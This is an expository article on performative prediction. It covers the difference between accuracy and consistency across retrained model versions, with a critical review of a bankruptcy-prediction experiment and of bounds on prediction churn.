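# Model consistency and accuracy for predictors that are repeatedly retrained and deployed

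## Predictors that change their own data, and what accuracy leaves out

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it has to predict. A credit score affects who can repay, a traffic forecast sends drivers onto the road it predicts will be fastest, and a video ranking changes what people watch. Organisations usually keep retraining such models on recent data and deploying the new versions. Accuracy measures how well predictions match outcomes, while model consistency measures how closely each version matches the last. Neither implies the other. A bank can replace its credit model every quarter with a near copy that is wrong about the same people every time. It can also hold accuracy at 90% while each new version reverses the decision on up to one applicant in five.

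In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome, so theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered this objection in 1954 by showing that a published forecast can still come true under certain conditions. Let $R(\hat{y})$ be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $\hat{y}$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point $R(\hat{y}) = \hat{y}$, and the published forecast comes true. There may be several such points, and the argument doesn't show that any of them is a good outcome.

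*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) brought the problem into machine learning by replacing the single public forecast with a model that scores many people at once.

### The deployment loop

Take a bank that uses a model to predict which loan applicants will default. Its routine has five steps.

1. Train. The bank fits a model to past borrowers: their incomes, their open credit lines, and whether each of them defaulted.
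2. Deploy. The model scores new applicants. The bank lends to those below some level of risk and charges the riskier ones more.
3. People respond. Borrowers with high rates find it harder to repay. Applicants learn what the model rewards and adjust their finances to suit.
4. Collect data. The bank records the new applicants and, in time, who repaid.
5. Retrain. The bank fits a new model to the new records and goes back to step 2.

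*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two effects in step 3. The bank might handle the effect of interest rates by predicting default at a given rate. Changes in applicants' behaviour are harder to handle because they break the correlations that the model learned from older records. *Performative Prediction made practical*, from ICLR Blogposts, describes the problem from an engineer's perspective. The model does very well on the test set and in its first weeks of use, then gets worse over some months as repeat applicants work out how to pass.

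To state this exactly, write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. In a simple credit model these are one weight per feature and a constant. The distribution map is the rule that gives, for any model the bank might deploy, the data the world would then produce:

$$\theta \mapsto D(\theta)$$

The map leaves out every other reason for data to change, such as a recession. Its output also depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times, whatever the bank deployed in between. Later work relaxes this second assumption.

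Next, let $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, Q)$ be the average loss of model $\theta$ on data drawn from $Q$, where the loss is a numerical penalty for a bad prediction. Retraining, or repeated risk minimization in the technical literature, picks the model with the lowest risk on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_t))$$

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

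$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns it unchanged:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{PS}))$$

And the performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk of all:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

The last two formulas look similar but use different data. The definition of the stable model holds the data fixed while the bank compares candidates, whereas the definition of the optimum evaluates each candidate on the data its own deployment would produce. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes a stable model as a fixed point of retraining and an optimal one as a minimizer of its own deployed risk. By definition, the optimum never has a higher performative risk than a stable model, but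 stability and optimality are otherwise unrelated in general.

A stable predictor can be very far from the optimal one. ICLR Blogposts gives the example of a shop setting a price, where the loss is lost revenue instead of prediction error and demand falls linearly as the price rises. In an illustrative case, the shop sells 12 units at a price of 6 and loses 3 sales for each price increase of 1. Revenue is highest at a price of 5, where the shop sells 15 units and earns 75. But a shop that retrains treats last month's demand as fixed, so a higher price always looks better while demand is positive. The only stable price is 10, where demand is zero and the shop therefore expects to earn nothing at any price.

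### Three numbers called accuracy

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. It can be computed on any of three different sets of data, and people often report it without saying which one.

Training-data accuracy uses the data the bank fitted the model to, or data held out from the same records. For version $\theta_t$, those records come from $D(\theta_{t-1})$, when applicants were responding to the previous model. Deployed accuracy uses data from $D(\theta_t)$, after applicants have responded to the new model. Fixed-sample accuracy uses the same outside set of labelled cases for every version.

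Before launch an evaluator usually has training-data accuracy, typically from the held-back slice, and sometimes fixed-sample accuracy as well. Deployed accuracy does not exist yet, because nobody has seen how people will respond. The missing part has a simple expression, which comes from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ its proposed replacement, then

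$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

The bank can estimate the first term today. The bracketed term is the effect of the launch and can be positive or negative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the bracketed term "steering", which means changing people's behavior so that it is easier to predict. If a bank charged everyone it rated risky an interest rate they couldn't afford, most of them would default, and its deployed accuracy would rise. So even deployed accuracy, the most relevant of the three numbers, doesn't show whether a model predicted applicants' behavior well or changed it to fit the predictions.

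A fixed sample avoids this because its data don't change, so any difference between versions must come from the versions themselves. But *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 Google paper on model updates by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, points out that the real population drifts away from a fixed test set, and that a team that tries many changes on the same set will find some that look good by luck. In a performative setting, the sample is also less relevant because the people in it were responding to an earlier model, or to none.

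Accuracy is also hard to measure after deployment, because the bank sees the finances of every applicant but learns about repayment only from those it lends to. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which this misleads the bank even though applicants do not respond to the model. A single feature $x$ equals $-1$ for 90% of applicants and $+1$ for the other 10%, and all of them would repay. The model has one weight $\theta$ between 0 and some maximum $B$, and the bank lends whenever $\theta x$ is at least zero. If the bank could see every outcome, the best weight would be 0, which gives everyone a loan. But if it starts with any positive weight, it lends only to the $+1$ group and sees all of them repay, so retraining raises the weight to $B$, and further retraining leaves it there. The model is then right about every borrower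 in the bank's records, but it rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

### Measuring consistency

Consistency needs two models and no outcomes. There are three common ways to measure it.

- The model gap is the distance between the parameters of consecutive models: $\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|$. Zero means no change.
- Cosine model consistency is the cosine of the angle between the two parameter vectors: $\dfrac{\theta_t \cdot \theta_{t-1}}{\|\theta_t\|\,\|\theta_{t-1}\|}$. It runs from $-1$ for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
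- Churn is the share of cases on which the two models give different predictions: $\Pr\big[f_{\theta_t}(x) \neq f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\big]$, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the prediction of model $\theta$ for case $x$.

The term "model consistency" comes from *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025), where it refers only to the cosine. The gap and the cosine are calculated only from the models' parameters, and the cosine doesn't depend on the parameters' overall size. Churn is calculated only from the models' decisions, so it depends on which applicants the bank includes. For example, the same two models may agree on nearly all of last year's applicants but disagree on many of this year's.

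All three are available on the day the new model is ready. Churn needs cases but no labels, as Cormier and colleagues note, so a bank can run both versions on old applications and count the differences. The bank can't measure deployed accuracy until borrowers repay or default, which makes it tempting to use consistency as a substitute.

Accuracy is generally a poor stand-in for consistency, because two models' accuracies do not in general determine how often the models disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that churn, the share of cases on which two models disagree, is at most the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on up to 20% of cases, or on none if they make the same mistakes. If both models are perfect, churn is zero.

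That proof assumes that both models face the same outcomes, an assumption that performative prediction removes. For example, some borrowers might repay at a low interest rate and default at a high one. If one version of the model rates them as risky, the bank charges them a high rate and they default. If the next version rates them as safe, they pay a low rate and repay. Both versions are right about all these borrowers after deployment, yet churn between the two is 100%. Real borrowers' behavior depends less on the rate, but the example shows that even perfect deployed accuracy does not limit how much successive models can differ.

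### Two other things called consistency

For language models, "consistency" usually means that one model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) defines repeatability as how similar in meaning the answers are when the same prompt is entered several times, and reproducibility as how similar they are across five rewordings of it. Both vary the input or the random draw while keeping the model fixed, whereas consistency between versions concerns whether the answer to the same input changes when the model does. A language model and its successor could each answer every rewording of a question identically and still give different answers from each other.

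In both ideas, an average can hide many changes in individual results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on reworded questions from four benchmarks, with random sampling switched off. Overall accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 on a set of factual questions, accuracy by majority vote across the wordings was only 2.3 points below accuracy on the original wording, yet the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade on 21.8% of the questions.

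The other related property is how steady a model's accuracy stays over time. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses 1.35 million loans to measure how much a credit model's performance changes from one year to the next, both in ranking borrowers by risk and in matching its stated probabilities to actual default rates. One policy in the study never updates the model. That policy is perfect by every measure of consistency between versions, since there is only one version, but its performance can still swing as the borrowers change. In the study's data, retraining only when certain warning signs appeared gave steadier performance than retraining every year.

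### Why anyone wants a consistent model

The most concrete reason to keep predictions consistent is that changes affect the people being scored. An applicant who got a loan last year and has the same finances today expects to get one again. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) describe an update that leads to denials for people whom the old model would have approved, even though the new model is more accurate on average. In medicine, they note, an update can change the treatment a particular patient receives. Cormier and colleagues add the engineers' complaint that changes without improvement confuse users, disrupt software that relies on the predictions, and make it harder to establish that the new version is better.

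Retraining also requires computing, checking and sign-off. Perdomo and colleagues observe that a stable model does not need retraining, because retraining would return the same parameters. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on the loss function and on how strongly people respond to the predictions.

The third attraction is that the distance between successive versions can help diagnose whether the loop is settling. If the distance shrinks, the loop may be settling, and Perdomo and colleagues plot it in their credit simulations for this reason. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe checking stability directly by collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether it beats the current one. If it does not, the current model is stable. They compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.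 A better model may still exist, and no equally simple check can rule that out, because data collected under one model do not in general show how people would respond to another.

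## Company bankruptcy: the experiment that defined model consistency

The term "model consistency" comes from an example in which a public authority predicts which companies will go bankrupt. Companies respond by changing their finances, and some survive as a result. Deployment therefore changes the model's inputs and, for some companies, the correct prediction. Zhong and colleagues wanted a classifier that stabilizes under this feedback, even when no straight line separates healthy companies from failing ones. They also needed a metric for whether it had stabilized.

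### From a distance to an angle

Earlier papers used the model gap, but Zhong and colleagues object that it depends on the scale of the parameters. If a classifier outputs the sign of $\theta x$, doubling $\theta$ changes none of its decisions, yet the gap between $\theta$ and $2\theta$ is $|\theta|$. So they compare the directions of the parameter vectors using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for $\theta$ and $2\theta$. For logistic regression, $\theta$ contains the feature weights and the constant, and for a neural network it contains all the network's weights in one vector.

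Their own classifier needs a different calculation, because nobody can write its parameters down as a list. It treats each company's figures $x$ as a point $\phi(x)$ in a space with many more dimensions, possibly infinitely many, where a flat boundary can do the work of a curved one. Training never requires $\phi(x)$ itself, only inner products, and a kernel function $K(x, x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ supplies those directly. The trained model is a weighted sum of its training cases, $\theta = \sum_i a_i y_i \phi(x_i)$, where $y_i$ is $+1$ for a bankrupt company and $-1$ for a solvent one, and $a_i$ is the weight that training gives to case $i$. If primes mark the previous round's cases and weights, multiplying out gives

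$$\theta_t \cdot \theta_{t-1} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i y_i \, a'_j y'_j \, K(x_i, x'_j)$$

Pairing a model with itself in the same formula gives its squared length, so the whole cosine comes from kernel values.

The cosine and the gap are closer relatives than they look. If $u_t$ is the model $\theta_t$ rescaled to length 1, then

$$\text{model consistency} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|u_t - u_{t-1}\|^2$$

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses this identity in a dispute, discussed below, about comparing learned representations of items. For retrained models, the identity means that cosine consistency differs from the model gap only in ignoring the models' lengths. Perdomo and colleagues also rescaled the gap in their credit simulations, but by dividing every round's gap by the length of the initial model. This puts the gaps on a convenient scale and still reflects changes in the model's length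 from round to round.

### A classifier that adjusts to its own feedback

Zhong and colleagues call their method NP²M², for "Nonlinear Performative Prediction via Maximum Margin". It is a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. In each round it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i\,\theta\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)$$

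The squared length favours small weights, which correspond to a wide margin. The sum penalizes companies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The user can freely choose the number $C$, which sets the balance between the two terms.

The right choice depends on how much the deployed model changes the data. Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, usually bounds the distance between whole data distributions, which is hard to measure. Zhong and colleagues instead bound changes in prediction error. They take two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and the two models that retraining would produce from them. They select the cases that one retrained model gets wrong or only narrowly right, and score those cases along the direction in which the two retrained models differ. They then compare the average score on the data produced under $\theta$ with the average on the data produced under $\theta'$.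 The difference may be at most $\varepsilon\|\theta - \theta'\|$.

Writing $G(\theta)$ for the model that retraining produces after $\theta$, they prove that

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \varepsilon C\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

The term $\frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least 1, so changing its slope by $s$ moves its minimum by at most $s$. Replacing the data from $\theta$ with the data from $\theta'$ changes the slope, along the line between the two minima, by at most $C$ times the difference in average error, which the definition of $\varepsilon$ caps. If $\varepsilon C < 1$, every round therefore brings the model closer to a single stable model. Perdomo and colleagues have a more general theorem of this kind, but it includes a smoothness constant that the user can't set.

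With a limited sample, the requirement becomes $\varepsilon C < \frac{1}{2}$. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $2\varepsilon C$, with a probability that rises with the sample size, until the distance falls below a small threshold $\delta$. To try to meet this requirement, the algorithm estimates $\varepsilon$ from the new data after each deployment, averages that with its earlier estimates, sets $C = \alpha/\bar\varepsilon$ and retrains. Zhong and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.49$. When the data react strongly, $C$ falls and the model's weights shrink.

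The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The theorem requires a value of $\varepsilon$ that holds for every pair of models, but the algorithm uses an average of past estimates, which individual rounds can exceed. The definition also refers to the direction of the next retraining step, which has not happened yet when the algorithm estimates $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm uses the direction of the last step instead. Even if all the assumptions hold, the limited-sample factor is 0.98 with $\alpha = 0.49$, so as much as 67% of the initial distance could remain after 20 rounds, and 13% after 100.

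*Performative Prediction in the Wild* (2026), a follow-up from Hong Kong Baptist University, also measures sensitivity and adjusts the training objective to match, but it measures sensitivity through the gradient of the loss. It again evaluates methods on accuracy and performative stability.

### Seven methods and seventeen settings

Zhong and colleagues compared NP²M² with six existing methods. Three of those aim at a stable model:

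- Refitted logistic regression trains a new linear model from scratch in each round.
- Repeated gradient descent, also with logistic regression, takes one step per round from the current model.
- The neural network has two hidden layers of eight neurons and retrains each round. It follows *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, whose theory assumes that data respond to a model's predictions rather than directly to its parameters.

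The others aim at the performative optimum:

- The two-stage method estimates the distribution map, then minimizes performative risk as if the estimate were correct.
- PerfGD, from *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021), begins with ordinary gradient steps and then adds an estimate of how the data will move to each gradient.
- DFO(λ), from Liu, Li and Wai (2023), in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, deploys randomly perturbed models and uses only the losses it observes to decide where to go next.

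One of the two synthetic datasets is linear, with 100 cases in each of two classes and 50 features, 10 of which are noise. In the other, which is nonlinear, 250 points form a ring around another 250, with some noise, so a straight boundary does little better than chance.

Each synthetic dataset had two kinds of feedback. Under feature feedback, the features become $X_0 - d\theta$, which moves every case in the direction that lowers its score, and moves it further when $d$ is larger. Under label feedback, the features don't change, but a case that the model classifies correctly may switch to the other class. According to the paper's text, cases near the boundary are the most likely to switch, and a smaller $d$ means more switching. Each kind of feedback had three values of $d$, for a total of twelve synthetic settings.

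The company data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Taiwanese Bankruptcy Prediction* (2020), which has 95 financial features for each of 6,819 companies between 1999 and 2009 and defines bankruptcy by the Taiwan Stock Exchange's rules. *Datasets for Advanced Bankruptcy Prediction* (2024), a survey of such data, warns that the dataset may be too small to train a machine learning model well. Only 220 of the companies (about 3.23%) went bankrupt, so a model that predicted every company would stay solvent would be about 97% accurate. Zhong and colleagues therefore kept all 220 bankrupt companies and only 220 of the solvent ones, which lowers that model's accuracy to 50%. As a result, their accuracy figures describe an artificial population in which half the companies went bankrupt.

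In this experiment, companies can change 85 of the 95 features, and bankrupt companies can become solvent. The parameter $d$ sets the strength of both effects and takes five values from 100 to 1,000.

The protocol was the same throughout. In round $t$, the researchers trained and deployed $\theta_t$, collected the data it produced, and measured its accuracy on those data (its deployed accuracy). They then computed the cosine between $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t-1}$. They ran 100 rounds, discarded the first 20 to let the models settle, averaged the results from the remaining 80, and repeated the procedure ten times.

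### How the two scores combine

The results include almost every combination of accuracy and consistency.

| Combination | Method | Data and feedback | Accuracy | Cosine consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | NP²M² | Rings, features, $d=0.3$ | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Accurate, inconsistent | Neural network | Rings, features, $d=0.3$ | 0.974 | 0.099 |
| Inaccurate, consistent | Two-stage | Linear, features, $d=50$ | 0.503 | 0.917 |
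| Inaccurate, reversing | PerfGD | Rings, labels, $d=5$ | 0.374 | −0.947 |
| Weak company feedback | NP²M² | Bankruptcy, $d=100$ | 0.877 | 0.792 |
| Strong company feedback | NP²M² | Bankruptcy, $d=1{,}000$ | 0.813 | 0.514 |

On the rings with $d = 0.3$, the neural network's accuracy is within a percentage point of NP²M²'s, but its consistency is close to zero. Networks with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions, so the low consistency doesn't establish that the network's decisions kept changing.

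The two-stage result should worry a bank or regulator most. The method is no more accurate than a coin toss, yet its successive versions point in almost the same direction. Repeated gradient descent and PerfGD show the same pattern in that setting, with accuracy of 0.506 each and consistency of 0.916 and 0.917 respectively. Someone who watched only the consistency score would conclude that all three had nearly settled, and might well leave them running.

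Nor did the feedback make good predictions impossible. Suppose a linear model has feature weights $w$ and a constant $b$. After everyone responds, the score of a case is

$$w\cdot(x - dw) + b = w\cdot x + b - d\|w\|^2$$

Every score falls by $d\|w\|^2$, so raising the constant by the same amount would restore every decision the model would have made on undisturbed data. A linear model that accounts for the response therefore loses no accuracy. The two-stage method is designed to learn this kind of response, but its guarantee depends on assuming the right form for the distribution map.

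PerfGD's cosine of $-0.947$ corresponds to an angle of about 161 degrees, so each model is nearly the reverse of the last. A likely cause is the label feedback, which turns some correct predictions into errors and never does the opposite. A linear model starts near 50% accuracy on the rings, and the feedback lowers that to 37.4%. Most of the labels then contradict the current model, so the next update pushes the weights towards the opposite model, and the feedback has the same effect on that one. If every consecutive pair were 161 degrees apart, models two rounds apart would be within about 38 degrees of each other, so the method would be alternating between nearly opposite models instead of wandering. A model gap would also have shown a large change, but unlike the cosine, it wouldn't have distinguished a reversal from a long step in the same direction.

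### Is there a trade-off?

The bankruptcy results show no sign of a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, though one might expect it because a model that can't change much can't adapt much.

| Method | Accuracy / consistency, $d=100$ | Accuracy / consistency, $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| NP²M² | 0.877 / 0.792 | 0.813 / 0.514 |
| PerfGD | 0.804 / 0.673 | 0.735 / 0.467 |
| Repeated gradient descent | 0.797 / 0.669 | 0.744 / 0.461 |
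| Refitted logistic regression | 0.783 / 0.634 | 0.730 / 0.441 |
| Neural network | 0.740 / 0.019 | 0.722 / 0.018 |
| Two-stage | 0.713 / 0.152 | 0.686 / 0.106 |
| DFO(λ) | 0.536 / 0.471 | 0.546 / 0.469 |

At $d = 100$, the four most accurate methods are also the four most consistent, in the same order. As feedback gets stronger, accuracy and consistency fall for all four. NP²M² has the highest consistency in all seventeen settings and the highest accuracy in fifteen of them.

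The two exceptions come from the linear data with label feedback. At $d = 10$, the neural network has an accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 77.5% for NP²M², but its consistency is 0.014, compared with 0.789. At $d = 7.5$, the accuracies are 74.4% and 73.1%, and the consistency scores are 0.015 and 0.733. Choosing between the methods in these two settings does involve a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. But the network's consistency stays between 0.004 and 0.135 in all seventeen settings, while its accuracy ranges from 55.2% to 97.4%, so its low consistency is unlikely to be a result of high accuracy.

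Comparing methods that use the same kind of model is more informative. On the linear data with feature feedback at $d = 30$, repeated gradient descent is more consistent than refitted logistic regression (0.920 against 0.863) but much less accurate (0.538 against 0.680). Gradient descent starts each round from the current model and takes one small step, so successive versions tend to be similar. In this setting the small steps apparently reduced accuracy. On the bankruptcy data at $d = 100$, however, gradient descent does better on both measures. Whether small steps reduce accuracy seems to depend on the feedback, but they raise the consistency score in either case.

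Zhong and colleagues also ran the bankruptcy experiment with their method's $\alpha$ set to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.49. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a stronger guarantee, with a limited-sample factor of 0.4 per round at 0.2 and 0.98 at 0.49. Consistency and accuracy stayed broadly similar across the four settings, though accuracy was slightly lower at 0.2, which the researchers attribute to the smaller $C$. This is some evidence that guaranteeing convergence slightly reduces accuracy, but the more accurate models at 0.49 were not visibly less consistent.

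### When the size of the model matters

The argument for the cosine was that $\theta$ and $2\theta$ are equivalent because they make the same decisions. That is true if the cases' features stay fixed, but the features change under the feedback that Zhong and colleagues defined.

Perdomo and colleagues derive this form of feedback from people's incentives. A person who moves from $x$ to $x'$ gains a score reduction of $\theta\cdot(x - x')$ but incurs a penalty of $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\|x' - x\|^2$, which grows with the square of the distance moved. The best response is $x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$, where the marginal gain equals the marginal penalty. Doubling the weights $\theta$ doubles the gain from each unit of change, so people move twice as far.

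Suppose a regulator flags a company when its score is positive, and the only feature is its debt ratio $x$. One model uses the score $x - 3$ and its successor uses $2x - 6$. Both flag every company with a ratio above 3, and the cosine between their parameters is 1. If $d = 1$, companies cut their ratios by 1 under the earlier model and by 2 under its successor. A company that starts at 4.5 ends at 3.5 under the earlier model and is flagged, but it ends at 2.5 under the successor and passes. The same holds for every company that starts between 4 and 5. If the parameters doubled in every round, consistency would stay at 1 while companies cut their ratios by more each time. A cosine consistency of 1 therefore doesn't establish performative stability, which requires retraining to return the same parameters, including their magnitude.

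This matters for NP²M² in particular, because the method works by controlling $C$, and $C$ limits the size of the model. A model with $\theta = 0$ has an objective value of $C$, so the best model can do no worse, and hence $\|\theta\|^2 \le 2C$. Under feedback of the form $X_0 - d\theta$, a smaller model provokes a smaller response. If $C$ is small enough that every case falls inside the margin, the solution is simply

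$$\theta = \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i} y_i\,\phi(x_i)$$

For a given dataset, lowering $C$ further then shortens the model without changing its direction, so the gap would shrink and the cosine would stay the same. The convergence theorem is about the gap, but the experiment reports only the cosine. Reporting each model's length as well would have let readers calculate the gap.

Removing overall size also doesn't make the measure independent of units. Suppose two credit models put weights of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ on income and debt. Their cosine is 0. If debt is instead expressed in units a tenth as large, the debt figures grow tenfold and the debt weights shrink to a tenth. The models become $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, and their cosine rises to 0.98 even though every prediction is the same. NP²M² has a version of this problem because it represents its constant $b$ as a weight of $b/\tau$ on an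 extra feature, which has the fixed value $\tau$ in every case. The larger $\tau$ is, the less a shift in the decision threshold affects the consistency score.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) found the same weakness in recommendation models that represent users and items as vectors. Under one common training objective, rescaling individual dimensions leaves the model's output unchanged but changes the cosines between items. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* accepts the finding but attributes it to a mismatch between the training objective and the measure, and argues that keeping all vectors at length 1 during training removes the problem. That defence doesn't help much here, because none of the seven methods trains its parameters under such a constraint.

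### Uneven feedback and a misprinted formula

The researchers did not test all seven methods the same way. The formula $X_0 - d\theta$ subtracts the model's weights from a case's features, so it works only when there is one weight per feature. The kernel form of NP²M² and the neural network have no such weights, so the researchers simulated the response by generating 100 random points within distance $d$ of each case and moving the case to the point with the lowest score.

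Unlike the formula, the simulated response doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores, which is directly relevant to the cosine. Doubling every score leaves the lowest-scoring point where it was. With the formula, a case moves a distance of $d\|\theta\|$. If a logistic regression on the rings had weights of total length 0.1 and $d$ were 0.3, its cases would move by 0.03, while cases under NP²M² could move by up to 0.3. With long enough weights, the logistic regression would face the stronger response. Comparisons between NP²M² and the neural network on the rings are fair in this respect, but comparing either of them with the linear methods mixes the quality of the method with the strength of the feedback. For the bankruptcy data, the paper gives only the subtraction formula and doesn't explain how NP²M², which used a kernel there too, applied it.

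Label feedback has a different problem. The paper gives the probability that a correctly classified case switches class as

$$p = \frac{e^{dp^*}}{1 + e^{dp^*}}$$

where $p^*$ runs from 0 at the boundary to 1 for the case furthest from it on its side. This probability starts at one half and rises with distance. For $d = 5$ it reaches 0.993. But the text describes cases near the boundary as the most likely to switch, and a smaller $d$ as causing more switching, which is the opposite.

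The reported accuracies show that the printed formula is wrong, not the text. Under that formula, more than half of all correct predictions would become errors, on average, and no errors would become correct, so expected accuracy could never exceed 50%. NP²M² scores as high as 92.5%. A switching probability of $1 - p$ fits both the text and the results. It equals one half at the boundary and, for $d = 5$, 0.007 at the far end. The bankruptcy experiment's formula has the same shape and conflicts with its description in the same way. Most likely the code is right and the paper has a misprint, but anyone who rebuilds the experiment from the printed formula will run a different experiment.

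DFO(λ)'s consistency scores are close to meaningless. On the bankruptcy data they average about 0.47 over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.42. Five runs at 0.05 and five at 0.89 would produce those figures, as would many other patterns. The average also stays between 0.399 and 0.473 in all seventeen settings, whatever the data or the feedback, which suggests that it reflects the method's own randomness. Liu and colleagues add a random perturbation to each model before deploying it, keep the same perturbation for several deployments, and then draw a new one. Consecutive deployed models would be similar while the perturbation lasts and less similar when it changes. Zhong and colleagues don't specify whether they computed the cosine with or without the perturbation.

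Accuracy on the company data measures how well a model classifies companies it has already seen, after they have responded to it. The dataset contains 220 bankrupt companies and the experiment uses all of them, so each round's new data must consist largely of the same companies with altered figures. The paper describes no separate group of companies for testing. A flexible classifier can partly memorize the companies, which limits what the accuracy figures show.

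The fall in NP²M²'s own consistency on these data, from 0.792 to 0.514, is also hard to interpret. A cosine of 0.514 corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees, which is large for a method designed to converge, but some of that angle may be noise. Bankrupt companies switch to solvent at random, so two rounds of data collected under the same model would have different labels, and retraining on them would give different models. Stronger feedback causes more switching and therefore more noise. To separate noise from a failure to converge, the researchers could have deployed one model, drawn two datasets from the response to it, trained a model on each, and computed the cosine between the two trained models. If that cosine were also near 0.5, the method would have converged as far as data on 440 companies allow.

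## Routine model updates: how many individual predictions change

Two models trained on separate samples from the same population usually disagree about some people, even if nobody has responded to a prediction. When a bank compares this quarter's decisions with last quarter's, the differences therefore come from both noise and feedback. To separate the two, the bank has to know how much disagreement routine retraining produces by itself.

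Cormier and colleagues introduced the word "churn" in 2016 for classifiers that a company keeps improving and relaunching, in a setting without feedback. Churn is the number of cases on which two versions disagree, so both versions must score the same cases. If the bank compared the old model's decisions on last year's applicants with the new model's decisions on this year's, it would also be measuring how the applicants had changed.

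### How far accuracy limits churn

Cormier and colleagues give the example of a 90% accurate classifier and a 91% accurate replacement. In the best case, the replacement keeps every correct answer and fixes 1% of cases, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, the two models never err on the same case, so predictions change on the 10% of cases the old model got wrong and the 9% the new one gets wrong, and churn is 19%.

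Bhojanapalli and colleagues' bound, that churn is at most the sum of the two error rates, follows from counting mistakes, and so does a lower limit. In a two-class task, let $w$ be the share of cases that only the new model gets right (wins), $l$ the share that only the old model gets right (losses), and $b$ the share that both get wrong. The old model's error rate is $e_1 = w + b$ and the new one's is $e_2 = l + b$. The models disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

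$$C = w + l = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

The shared mistakes $b$ can't be negative and can't exceed the smaller error rate. Therefore

$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; C \;\le\; e_1 + e_2$$

With more than two classes, the models' predictions can also differ when both are wrong. This adds at most $b$ to churn, so the bounds still hold.

High accuracy therefore limits churn when model versions are tested on the same data. The neural network that scored 0.974 for accuracy and 0.099 for cosine consistency would have had churn of at most 5.2% if its versions had kept that accuracy on one shared sample. At 75% accuracy, churn could be as high as 50%.

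The gain in accuracy is $g = w - l$. In a two-class task, churn and this gain together determine the share of cases that get worse, $l = (C - g)/2$. In the worst case above, accuracy improves by one point, but the updated model makes new errors on 9% of cases.

Higher churn also makes it harder to establish that the improvement exists. With 1% churn, Cormier and colleagues need to label only 10 of the cases on which the models differ. With 19% churn they estimate almost 1,000, which looks optimistic. According to their table, the new model must win 527 of 1,000 labelled cases to reach statistical significance, but a model that wins 10 times in 19 averages 526, so the team would miss the improvement about half the time. For a 95% chance of detecting it, they would need to label roughly 3,900 cases.

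### Why predictions change without feedback

A new model is usually trained on a new sample of people. Training a neural network also involves chance, because it typically starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. These differences matter because there are usually many models that fit the data well. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study this group of models, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. Its members have almost the same average performance but can make different predictions for the same person, and small chance differences in the sample or the training process determine which one the bank gets.

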